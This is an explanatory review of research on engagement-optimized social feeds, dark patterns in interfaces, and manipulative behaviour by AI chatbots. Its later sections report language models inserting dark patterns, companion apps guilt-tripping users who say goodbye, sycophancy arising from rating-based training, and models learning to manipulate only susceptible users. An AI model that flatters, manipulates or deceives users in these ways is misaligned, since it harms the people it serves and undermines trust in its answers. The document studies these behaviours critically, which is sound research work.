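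People rated their feelings from 0 to 100 in short surveys inside the feed. With fewer hostile posts, they were about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad. With more, both feelings rose by similar amounts. But when the researchers asked afterwards about emotions over the whole week, they found no reliable difference, so the changes probably didn't last.

Findings on well-being differ between studies that change people's feeds and studies in which people leave the platform. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being from switching X's algorithm on or off for seven weeks. Stray and colleagues also found none after several months, though people with altered feeds reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of that difference came from two of the altered feeds, one that added news and one that showed posts challenging political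 stereotypes. A feed can therefore be better for society in some respects but slightly less pleasant to read.

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) found that deactivating Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm election raised people's subjective well-being but left them knowing less about the news. According to an earlier version of the paper, the researchers asked 2,844 users how much money they would want for deactivating, then randomly chose some of them to do it and checked that they had. The people who deactivated spent less time online and more time watching TV alone and seeing friends and family.

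After the break, people who had deactivated Facebook used it much less than those who had kept their accounts. They also wanted 14% less money to deactivate it again, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?* The amount they wanted before the break therefore seems to have overstated what Facebook was worth to them. They may have been using it out of habit, or may not have known what a month without it was like.

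The gain in well-being after deactivation may not come from removing the ranking, because deactivation also removes the ads, the messages, the arguments with relatives and the news. People also know that they have deactivated and may expect to feel better. In the experiments that changed only the feed, well-being stayed about the same. The amount of time people spend may matter more than the order of the posts, or a better order may help too little for these experiments to detect.

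### Political attitudes

In Guess and colleagues' experiment, people given a chronological feed on Facebook or Instagram saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more from moderate friends. Three months of the chronological feed had no significant effect on how far apart people were on the issues, how they felt about the other party or how much they knew about politics. Other experiments run with Meta, which owns both platforms, limited reshared posts, showed people less from like-minded sources or removed political ads. Stray and colleagues report that none of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization either.

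The obvious reading is that feed algorithms have little influence on people's politics. Gauthier and colleagues' trial on X suggests a reason for caution. Switching the algorithm off had no effect on political attitudes there either, but switching it on did:

| Started on the chronological feed | Stayed on it | Switched to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 20% | 25% |
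| Did not have a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33% | 41% |
| Followed at least one conservative account | 8% | 12% |

People who switched also gave higher priority to issues that Republicans emphasize, such as immigration and crime. On a combined index, the shift in a conservative direction was 0.12 standard deviations.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute this asymmetry partly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm promoted conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. A chronological feed still shows those users the activists' posts, so switching the algorithm off doesn't undo its earlier influence. If the same is true on Facebook, the null result there shows what happens when people lose an algorithm they have used for years, but not how it affected them during those years.

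But the 24% of participants who started on the chronological feed were unusual, because the algorithm was the default and many of them must have chosen to avoid it. The algorithm might have had less effect on people who were happy to use it from the beginning. The results also come from one platform in one summer, and they don't show that promoting conservative content was a by-product of engagement optimization.

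The shift was also limited, as neither switch significantly affected party loyalty or affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses this trial in a model of the wider debate and reports that a chronological feed would consistently make the debate less segregated. That could be true even if no individual's attitudes changed measurably, but the result comes from a model rather than from observing a whole platform.

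Affective polarization did change when researchers targeted hostile posts directly. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, people who saw 91% fewer hostile posts than their control group for a week felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale, with a margin of error from almost zero to four degrees. People who saw more hostile posts felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate these changes with three years or more of the rise in American polarization, which sounds like a lot mainly because the rise has been slow.

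About three-quarters of the participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience on X, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The changes had no measurable effect on how long people stayed, how often they visited or how much they shared and liked. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. A feed may therefore fill up with hostility because it favors politics, and much political posting is hostile, even if hostility itself doesn't keep people on the site.

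Stray and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect over a much longer period. On average, their five alternative feeds narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by 1.5 degrees. The feeds also reduced the study's overall index of polarization, which also covers willingness to be friends with the other side, by 0.027 standard deviations. They found no effect on news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. The researchers expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect, since it would reach phones and give politicians and journalists a reason to post differently. That is plausible, but an experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand scattered users can't test it.

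Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues found that quitting Facebook for four weeks reduced polarization. It also left people knowing less about current events, so the overall effect was not clearly a gain for democracy.

The largest measured effects of engagement-optimized feeds are on how long people use social media. The effects on momentary mood are modest and brief. Changing a feed has had no detectable effect on well-being and has shifted political attitudes slightly or not at all.

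### What the courts have decided

Juries have been less hesitant than researchers to find that these platforms cause harm. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young user, who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Campaigners welcomed that verdict and one in New Mexico the day before (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The Los Angeles verdict held the companies liable for designing their services to be addictive, and in June a judge refused to overturn it (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). The award was $6 million (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

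A much bigger case ended without a verdict in August, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states that it had deliberately designed features to addict children (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The company will also cap the time children can spend on Facebook and Instagram each day, among other changes. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, had testified that the company focused on how often and how long people used its products, even at the expense of their mental well-being. His testimony describes the loop's objective fairly well, but it is one witness's account, and a settlement doesn't establish that the states' claims were true.

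The Techdirt opinion piece *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that experts keep rejecting the premise behind the verdicts. It also objects that the plaintiffs' lawyers relabeled editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects.

The feed experiments can't settle this dispute, because a jury decides whether a product harmed a particular person, and an average effect near zero is compatible with serious harm to a few people. The lawsuits are also about children and teenagers, while Milli, Piccardi, Stray and their colleagues all recruited adults, as did Allcott, Gentzkow and Song.

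## How much do dark patterns change what people choose?

A dark pattern is an interface design that pushes users toward choices they would not otherwise make, such as buying insurance they don't need. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010. The effects of a dark pattern are easier to measure than those of a feed because researchers usually have only a single choice to count. They can randomly assign people to see the same offer with or without the design and compare how many in each group accept it.

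### What each kind relies on

Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, link most dark patterns to cognitive biases, meaning regular departures from rational choice. Some of these biases have a plausible connection to an evolved drive, but others don't:

| Kind | Example | What it relies on | Link to an evolved drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | A subscription that takes one click to start and a long phone call to cancel | Effort and impatience | Weak |
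| Preselected option | A box for product insurance that is already checked | Sticking with the default | Weak |
| False urgency | A countdown to the end of a sale that never ends | Valuing scarce things more | Plausible |
| Shaming | A decline button labeled "No thanks, I like paying full price" | Wording, and the wish for approval | Plausible |
| Hidden costs | A handling fee that first appears on the last page of checkout | Reluctance to waste effort already spent | Weak |

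False urgency is closest to the animal cases. When food is running out, an animal that hesitates may get none, so it makes sense to hurry. A false countdown signals a shortage that doesn't exist, much as the shrike gives its alarm call when there is no hawk. Shaming may work through the wish for other people's approval, although nobody else is watching when someone clicks the button.

Obstruction doesn't need a cue. Even a perfectly rational customer might keep paying for another month to avoid a long phone call. Mathur and colleagues list no cognitive bias for services that are hard to cancel. Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025) do name one in *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*, the tendency to give too much weight to the present over the future. That tendency may well have evolved, but it would make people put off any tedious task, whoever created it.

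A preselected box can work simply because people overlook it or assume the default is sensible. Hidden costs supposedly work because people who have typed in their address and card number don't want to have done it for nothing. But starting again at another shop also takes time, so paying a $2.99 fee may be the customer's best remaining choice, even though the shop misled them about the price.

### How common they are

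Mathur and colleagues wrote a program that visited about 53,000 product pages on 11,000 English-language shopping sites, put items in the cart and tried to check out. They grouped the text it collected and searched the groups by hand for dark patterns. They found 1,818 on 1,254 sites, about 11% of the sites visited, and popular sites were more likely to have them.

More than half of the cases were low-stock messages (632) or countdown timers (393). Another 169 used shaming. Only 31 involved services that were hard to cancel, 7 involved products added to the cart without consent, and 5 involved hidden costs. These last figures are probably far too low, because the program read only text and often failed to reach the checkout, where hidden costs appear. In a test on 100 product pages, it reached the checkout on just 66.

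A low-stock message can be true. Mathur and colleagues checked suspicious sites every four hours for five days and found 234 cases of deception on 183 sites. They also found 22 outside companies that supplied shops with ready-made dark patterns, so a shop doesn't have to discover for itself what works on its customers.

Newer counts are much higher. The European Commission's *Behavioural study on unfair commercial practices in the digital environment* (2023) found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the most popular websites and apps in the European Union. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) reports that consumer protection agencies found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the sites and apps they examined in 2024, and more than one on 67%. The OECD's *Stronger consumer protections needed to address current and emerging harms consumers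 face* (2024) reports that dark patterns had affected nine out of ten people in a survey of over 35,000 across 20 countries.

These figures come from different methods, so they don't show that dark patterns became nine times as common after 2019. In the European study, people examined popular sites and apps of many kinds and counted features that a text search would miss, such as a less visible button. They also counted forced registration, which annoys people but may not change what they buy.

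### The identity theft experiments

How often a dark pattern appears doesn't show how well it works. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) reports two experiments that tested how much dark patterns change people's choices, using representative samples of American adults. In the first, nearly 2,000 people answered questions about privacy. The researchers then told them they had been signed up for an identity theft protection service, which would be free for six months and then bill them monthly unless they opted out.

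The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three versions of the offer. The control group could accept or decline on one screen. The mild version preselected accepting and marked it as recommended, and people who wanted to decline had to go through more screens that made declining sound careless. The aggressive version added pages about identity theft that people couldn't skip for several seconds, then a confusing final question in which "No, cancel" meant keeping the service.

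| Version | Accepted the service |
|---|---|
| Control | 11.3% |
| Mild | 25.8% |
| Aggressive | 41.9% |

If the control group's sign-up rate shows how many people wanted the service, the mild design led about 15 more people per 100 to sign up than wanted it, and the aggressive design led about 31 more. Less educated people were more susceptible to the mild design.

The price made no detectable difference. Some people saw a monthly price of $2.99 and others saw $8.99, and the two groups accepted about equally often. In the second experiment, with nearly 4,000 people, the prices were $8.99 and $38.99, and the result was the same. At $38.99 a month, someone who forgot to cancel would pay about $468 a year. Luguri and Strahilevitz conclude that the design of the choice mattered more than the price.

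Zac and colleagues' less dramatic explanation is that people may not have believed they would have to pay, in which case the price shouldn't have affected their decision. They hadn't entered any card details, and the researchers had told them only that the bills would go to a mailing address found from their zip code and internet connection. This doesn't explain the difference between the three versions, which all made the same claim about billing, but it does mean the acceptance rates could overstate how many people would accept a real charge.

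The second experiment also tested the tactics separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best, and they rely on people not finding, understanding or reaching the option they want. Loaded language and messages about what other people were choosing worked moderately well. Messages telling people to act now, the tactic that most resembles a false alarm call, didn't increase acceptance. Dark patterns can clearly change choices, but these results are weak support for the idea that they do it through evolved drives.

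It is odd, then, that countdown timers and low-stock messages were so common in Mathur and colleagues' data. They may work better for hotel rooms or concert tickets, which can sell out, than for identity theft protection. Shops may also use them because they are cheap and other shops have them. A shop that never tests its timer can keep a useless one for years, unlike a cuckoo's begging call, which persists only if hosts respond to it.

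### Anger and the acceptance threshold

The aggressive design angered people. The mild one more than doubled the number who accepted, without a comparable backlash. A company that wants to keep its customers might therefore do better with the mild design.

This resembles the threshold in Holen and colleagues' model of brood parasites, in which hosts do better by rejecting very intense signals once parasites are common enough. But the aggressive design still led more people to accept than any other version did. Anger could hurt the company only later, if people canceled, complained or stopped using its other products, and the experiment was too short to measure that.

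The acceptance rates give a rough idea of how many customers the aggressive design would have to drive away to cancel its gain. Out of every 100 people, it signed up about 16 more than the mild design. If losing a person's future business is as bad for the company as losing one of these subscriptions, the aggressive design pays off unless it also drives away at least 16 more people per 100. If future business is worth four times as much, driving away 4 more would cancel the gain. A company that expects to deal with each person only once has little reason to choose the mild design.

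The comparison with hosts is also loose. In the model, a host rejects an intense signal because of what it indicates about the sender, but people in the experiment may just have been annoyed by the extra screens, without concluding that the company was dishonest. An obstacle is also not really a signal, so even someone who distrusts it completely has to get past it.

### What happens when people have to pay

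Zac and colleagues built a website for a fictitious investment product called BeanStocks and recruited people in Britain to evaluate its design. Afterwards, a pop-up invited them to invest at least £10. Everyone who accepted went to the same payment page. The researchers revealed that the product was fake after people chose an amount but before they entered full card details.

The neutral offer had a green accept button and a red reject button. A second version made the reject button light gray. In the obstruction version, people saw two screens where they could only accept or ask for more information. The last version used shaming. Each group had about 450 people.

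| Version of the offer | Clicked to accept | Chose an amount to invest |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 48.8% | 7.9% |
| Gray reject button | 70.5% | 15.1% |
| Obstruction | 61.3% | 9.6% |
| Shaming | 55.4% | 11.3% |

All three designs increased the number of people who clicked to accept. On the payment page, only the gray button still had a clear effect. The effect of obstruction was small enough to be due to chance, and the evidence for shaming was borderline.

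Having to pay reduced the gray button's effect in percentage points but increased it relative to the neutral offer. The effect fell from about 22 points to 7, which fits Zac and colleagues' conclusion that having to pay makes dark patterns less effective. But the relative effect grew from a 44% increase in clicks to a 91% increase in the number of people choosing an amount, so a company could have nearly doubled its sales by changing the color of one button.

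Zac and colleagues suggest that the obstruction result was partly a backlash. But the first screens offered no way to decline, so some people may have clicked "accept" just to move on, without being persuaded, and then left when they reached a page with a cancel option. Either way, a later chance to back out removed most of the effect, which is why Zac and colleagues worry most about sites that already have a customer's card details and can charge them after a single click.

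Susceptibility hardly varied with income, education or, for the most part, age. This conflicts with Luguri and Strahilevitz's 2021 finding on education. In *A Systematic Review of User Experiments Measuring the Effects of Dark Patterns*, Schaffner, Heysen and Chetty (2026) found that such links with personal characteristics are uncommon across the experiments they reviewed, so the 2021 finding looks like an exception. They also found wide agreement that dark patterns change behavior, but large differences in how much.

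### Giving up privacy

Strahilevitz later studied choices about data with the legal scholar Matthew Kugler and others. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, they built a realistic video streaming site and asked more than 1,700 people to sign up and make six privacy choices. Some people saw repeated requests to reconsider, less visible information, defaults that favored sharing data, or extra clicks for anyone who wanted privacy. Several of these designs led people to give up more privacy, even some who had been told to protect it.

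*Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) describes two experiments on cookie banners, the pop-ups that ask for permission to track visitors. The first tested preselected options, more prominent buttons and obstruction, and found no effect because most participants agreed to tracking even without them. The second reversed the designs to favor privacy, and preselection and obstruction did change what people chose.

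The first result therefore doesn't show that people resist dark patterns. If most people already click "accept", a design that encourages them to accept can't have much effect. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) cites a warning that many of these experiments have small samples, and that people have become used to accepting because so many banners never gave them a real choice. After years of dark patterns, people may accept out of habit even when a banner doesn't use one.

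### Do language models produce dark patterns?

A language model can put dark patterns in a web page it designs, or use similar tactics in conversation. *Deception at Scale* (2025) cites a study in which Krauß and colleagues asked GPT-4 to design websites that made purchases or newsletter sign-ups more likely. They didn't ask for deceptive designs, but every site it produced contained at least one dark pattern, and GPT-4 gave no warning about them. It may have learned these designs from the web, where shops commonly use them.

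*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested conversations with 14 language models, using 660 prompts intended to draw out six kinds of behavior. Three other language models judged the answers, and human experts reviewed samples of the judgments.

| Behavior | What the judges looked for | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while summarizing or rephrasing it | 79% |
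| User retention | Trying to create a sense of friendship with the user | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing misinformation or advice on committing crimes, for example | 55% |
| Anthropomorphization | Giving the impression of being a person | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favoring the developer's own products | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Being even slightly dishonest to reinforce the user's views | 13% |

The average rate was 48%, and individual models ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Models from the same company tended to have similar rates, which suggests that a company's training choices affect the rate.

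Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke the behavior, so these rates don't describe ordinary conversations. Some of the categories also aren't clearly dark patterns. A model that writes misinformation on request is doing what the user wants, though leaving that category out would lower the average only to about 47%. A summary that changes the meaning of a text may just be a bad summary. A test of outputs can't show what developers intended, so it can't establish Kran and colleagues' claim that some models are "explicitly designed" to favor their developers' products.

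All 14 models came out in 2024 or earlier, so current models may behave differently. A later benchmark, *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025), contains 401 examples in seven categories of harm, each with a safe and an unsafe response. It is meant to give more detail about manipulative answers than a verdict of safe or unsafe.

Neither benchmark measures whether the behavior changes what people do. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) did, in an experiment where 360 people talked to chatbots about giving to charity. The chatbots' language projected different personalities, which affected how people felt and what they thought of the chatbot but had no direct effect on their donations. Some aspects of the language seemed to make people more willing to comply indirectly, by putting them in a negative mood. That finding is more tentative because the researchers hadn't predicted it.

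Dark patterns also work on language models. *DECEPTICON* (2025) tested web agents, models that use websites on a person's behalf. In one family of models, dark patterns succeeded against the smallest version 44% of the time and the largest 74%, although the largest was much better at completing its tasks. Letting another model reason for longer raised the rate from 39% to 71%. These agents have no hunger or wish for status for a website to exploit. They may have picked up human habits from the human writing they learned from, but their failures fit the evidence from people that a dark pattern can work without appealing to any drive.

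## Which drives do AI chatbots already act on?

Language models can produce many of the social cues that people used to get only from each other, and two human drives make people respond to these cues. Attachment draws people to those who listen, confide in them and seem to need them, so a chatbot can appeal to it by writing that it will miss a user who tries to cancel. The wish for approval makes people enjoy being told they were right. A friend's attention and agreement usually meant something, though not always, because a friend has limited time and may lose other friends by taking the wrong side. A chatbot doesn't have these constraints, so it can give attention and agreement to every user.

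### When users try to leave

People use companion chatbots for friendship, romance or emotional support. Their makers mostly earn money from subscriptions, ads and in-app purchases, so they gain when people keep talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied what these chatbots write when a user says goodbye.

The researchers audited six popular apps, using the language model GPT-4o to simulate the user. After four exchanges, the simulated user sent a stock farewell. The researchers collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app and sorted them by hand.

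| App | Replies with emotional manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that the chatbot would suffer, pressed the user to answer a question, or hinted at something the user would miss. In 13% of the manipulative replies, the chatbot wrote as if it could physically stop the user from leaving.

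The paper's headline average of 37% leaves out Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. Including Flourish lowers the average to 31%. Some of the replies may also have been fiction, because on three of the apps the researchers talked to popular characters. A character who grabs the user's arm, for example, may be playing a villain.

To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot built on GPT-4. Each person then said goodbye and got one of six replies, after which they could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

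| Reply to the farewell | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complaining that the user hadn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

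The paper reports that manipulative farewells raised engagement by up to 14 times. That figure must refer to the number of messages. The largest gain in time was 82 seconds. Part of the increase may be ordinary conversation, since a polite goodbye ends the exchange, while someone who wants to hear the "one more thing" has to write back. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving.

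A chatbot can't use the tactic unless the user says goodbye. In three sets of earlier chatbot conversations, only 12 to 23% included a goodbye, though more than half of the longest ones did.

These results are weak evidence that chatbots act on attachment. The reply that appealed to it most directly, "I exist solely for you", added the least time to the conversation. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect of any reply. Curiosity explained much of the hint's success, and anger explained some of the extra messages, because people stayed to tell the chatbot off.

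But these people had talked to the chatbot for 15 minutes. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15. We can't learn much from such short conversations about someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

Manipulative farewells can also harm the company. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 other people a single exchange from an imaginary app and asked how they would react. Their average likelihood of quitting the app, on a 100-point scale, was 46 after a neutral reply, 74 after the reply in which the chatbot describes grabbing the user's arm, and 70 after "I exist solely for you". People who saw either of the last two replies were also more willing to warn others about the app and more inclined to think the company deserved to be sued.

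The hint scored 43 and had no detectable penalty on any measure, although people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. So the reply that kept people longest was also the safest for the company. A company that tested its replies would drop the needy ones and keep the hint, much as Luguri and Strahilevitz's mild dark pattern got more sign-ups without much anger. However, people were predicting their behavior after reading one line from a fictional app, and they may act differently in practice.

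### Four weeks with a warmer chatbot

The best evidence on attachment comes from a longer trial by researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some of the chatbots acted as if they wanted a relationship more than others did, for example by using humor, simulating emotion, talking about their own supposed experiences and showing signs of interest in the user.

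The researchers controlled this with a steering vector, a list of numbers trained to capture relationship-seeking. If $h$ is the model's internal activity at some point in its processing and $v$ is the vector, the steered model continues with

$$h' = h + \lambda v.$$

The researchers used five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, which they made by varying $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 leaves the model unchanged, 1 gives the warmest version and −1 the coldest. This method let them control the exact amount of warmth, and users couldn't override it in conversation as they might override written instructions. The researchers also randomized whether people discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the chatbot had access to their earlier conversations.

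The differences below are between the warm versions ($\lambda$ above 0) and the cold ones ($\lambda$ below 0), averaged over the month. They are in points on 100-point scales, except for the two health measures.

| Measure | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
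| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Relying on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (could be chance) |

The warm chatbots' advantage in being engaging fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. About half of the drop came from people rating the warm chatbots lower over time, by 0.17 points per session, and the rest came from people rating the cold ones higher, by 0.19 points per session. After four weeks, people still found the warm chatbots more engaging.

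Sadness when conversations ended, the trial's main measure of attachment, instead rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with warmer ones. This rise was mainly due to the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. But feeling understood, which the researchers also counted as a sign of attachment, fell during the month, and faster with warmer chatbots.

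Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation of wanting from liking, like the one in Wyvell and Berridge's rats. The comparison is reasonable but loose. Feeling sad when a conversation ends isn't quite the same as wanting another, and because the trial fixed how often people talked, it couldn't measure whether they would have come back on their own. At the end of the trial, people could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. A surprising 44% did, but on average warm chatbots got no more goodbyes than cold ones. Better evidence for the interpretation is that four weeks with a warm chatbot increased people's intention to seek AI companionship. In a parallel trial with 1,506 people, a single conversation had no detectable effect on that intention a month later.

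The researchers also sorted participants by whether their liking and sadness had risen or fallen. For 23%, sadness rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. Random ups and downs would put some people in that group anyway, so the comparison between chatbots is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who got a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. When the conversations were also about personal matters, it was one more for every 11.

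Engagement, attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship all peaked at a warmth level of about $\lambda = 0.5$ and were lower for the warmest version. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel at a robot that looks almost human. A company that made its chatbot as affectionate as possible would therefore overshoot the peak, but one that adjusted the chatbot to users' reactions could stop near it. The researchers also scored 100 commercial models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a 10-point scale. The median model from 2025 matched a $\lambda$ of 0.28, which is not far from the peak.

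People could easily tell when a chatbot remembered earlier conversations, but this hardly affected how much they liked it. Even without this memory, people thought the warm chatbots were more personalized than the cold ones. A warm style may create much of the feeling that a chatbot knows you.

### Do users benefit?

De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness, apparently because users felt heard. Kirk and colleagues found that people felt better right after talking to a warm chatbot than a cold one, by 2.5 points out of 100, though this advantage shrank over the month.

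The trial found no lasting benefit. People completed standard questionnaires on loneliness, social contact, depression, anxiety and general well-being before and after the four weeks, and a warm chatbot had no detectable effect on their scores. These findings can all be true, because company can help someone for an evening without making them less lonely a month later.

People who talked about personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The personal conversations may not have done harm, though, because compared with people who had only one conversation, the personal group stayed about the same while the politics group improved. That comparison is only suggestive, since the one-conversation group was in a separate trial and the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two.

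Whether this is exploitation depends on what the person would otherwise have done. Spending ten minutes a day with a chatbot for no measurable benefit is a small loss unless it replaces a call to a friend, and the loss grows with the hours spent. The trial also recruited from the general population. A third of these adults had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. The people most at risk, and perhaps those with the most to gain, were therefore probably a small part of the sample.

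Researchers disagree about what to call the bond. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) uses the term "addiction-like" for the finding that people seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues are more cautious, because in addiction people continue despite harm and a larger dose usually increases dependence. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The review concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with them, but that the studies don't establish true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction.

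Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that some users grieve when an update changes a companion's personality. De Freitas and colleagues mention a similar reaction when Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature. These reactions show that the bond, whatever its right name, can be strong in some people, which an average over 2,028 ordinary adults could easily hide.

### How ratings produce flattery

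Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. It can arise without a company intending it, because developers commonly train chatbots partly on people's judgments of which of two answers is better, and people tend to like answers that agree with them.

In a standard version of this training, the developer first fits a score $r$ to the judgments, so that

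$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Suppose that people choose an agreeable answer over an equally good but franker one 60% of the time. The agreeable answer then scores higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Next, the developer trains the model to give answers with high scores while staying close to its original behavior. The ideal result is

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

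where a smaller $\beta$ means harder optimization. If the model originally gave the agreeable answer 20% of the time, the outcome depends heavily on $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Agreeable answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 0.2 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 94% |

The numbers are made up, but they illustrate how raters' mild preference for flattery can lead the model to flatter almost constantly. As with a social media feed, a correlation is enough to produce this behavior, in this case one between flattery and good ratings.

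The timing of the ratings adds to the problem. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually collect ratings after single interactions, when relationship-seeking is most appealing. In their trial, warmth had an 11-point advantage in the first session, nearly three times what remained by the twentieth.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulative answers. Even when only 2% of users did so, the models could learn to identify and manipulate them while behaving well toward everyone else. Training reinforced this behavior because it earned more reward from the 2% without losing any from the other users. Adding safety training or using another model to filter the training data helped in some cases but led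 to subtler manipulation in others.

The users were language models playing roles, so the experiment couldn't show how often real people give themselves away or reward such answers. A real case followed within months. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. Results from a trial with a small number of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off.

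The GPT-4o episode confirmed that ratings from real users can push a deployed model toward flattery, but not that such a model picks out susceptible users. GPT-4o flattered people so indiscriminately that they noticed within days. A model that flattered only the 2% of users who welcomed it would have caused far fewer complaints.

### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common flattery was in 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all 2,000 cases the forum had decided that they were, but the models endorsed what the person had done in 51% of them on average. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions,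 including forging a supervisor's signature. Developers have since replaced many of these models, so the rates may no longer hold.

The researchers then tested the effect on people. In two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either supported them or didn't. In a third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The flattering version of the chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did.

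| Experiment | Felt more "in the right" | Less willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's warmth | 62% | 28% |
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's supposed author | 43% | 21% |
| Own conflict, live chat | 25% | 10% |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment. It is harder to change someone's mind about a quarrel they remember than about one they have just read about, and a 10% change in what people say they will do is modest. None of the experiments checked whether people later apologized.

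They also compared flattering answers with unflattering ones rather than with no advice, so some of the difference may come from frank answers making people more willing to apologize, not from flattery making them less willing. The harm depends on what people would have done otherwise. Flattery may have changed little for someone who would have talked to nobody, but it replaced something useful for someone who would have asked a sensible friend. *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* (Parshall) quotes an expert who calls the discomfort of hearing such a friend's view "social friction" and says that people learn from it.

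People were more likely to think they were right when the reply took their side. A warm, humanlike style made no detectable difference, and neither did telling them that a human had written the reply. This suggests that approval works separately from the cues that led Kirk and colleagues' participants to become attached. A chatbot with a cold style could still persuade someone that they owe nobody an apology.

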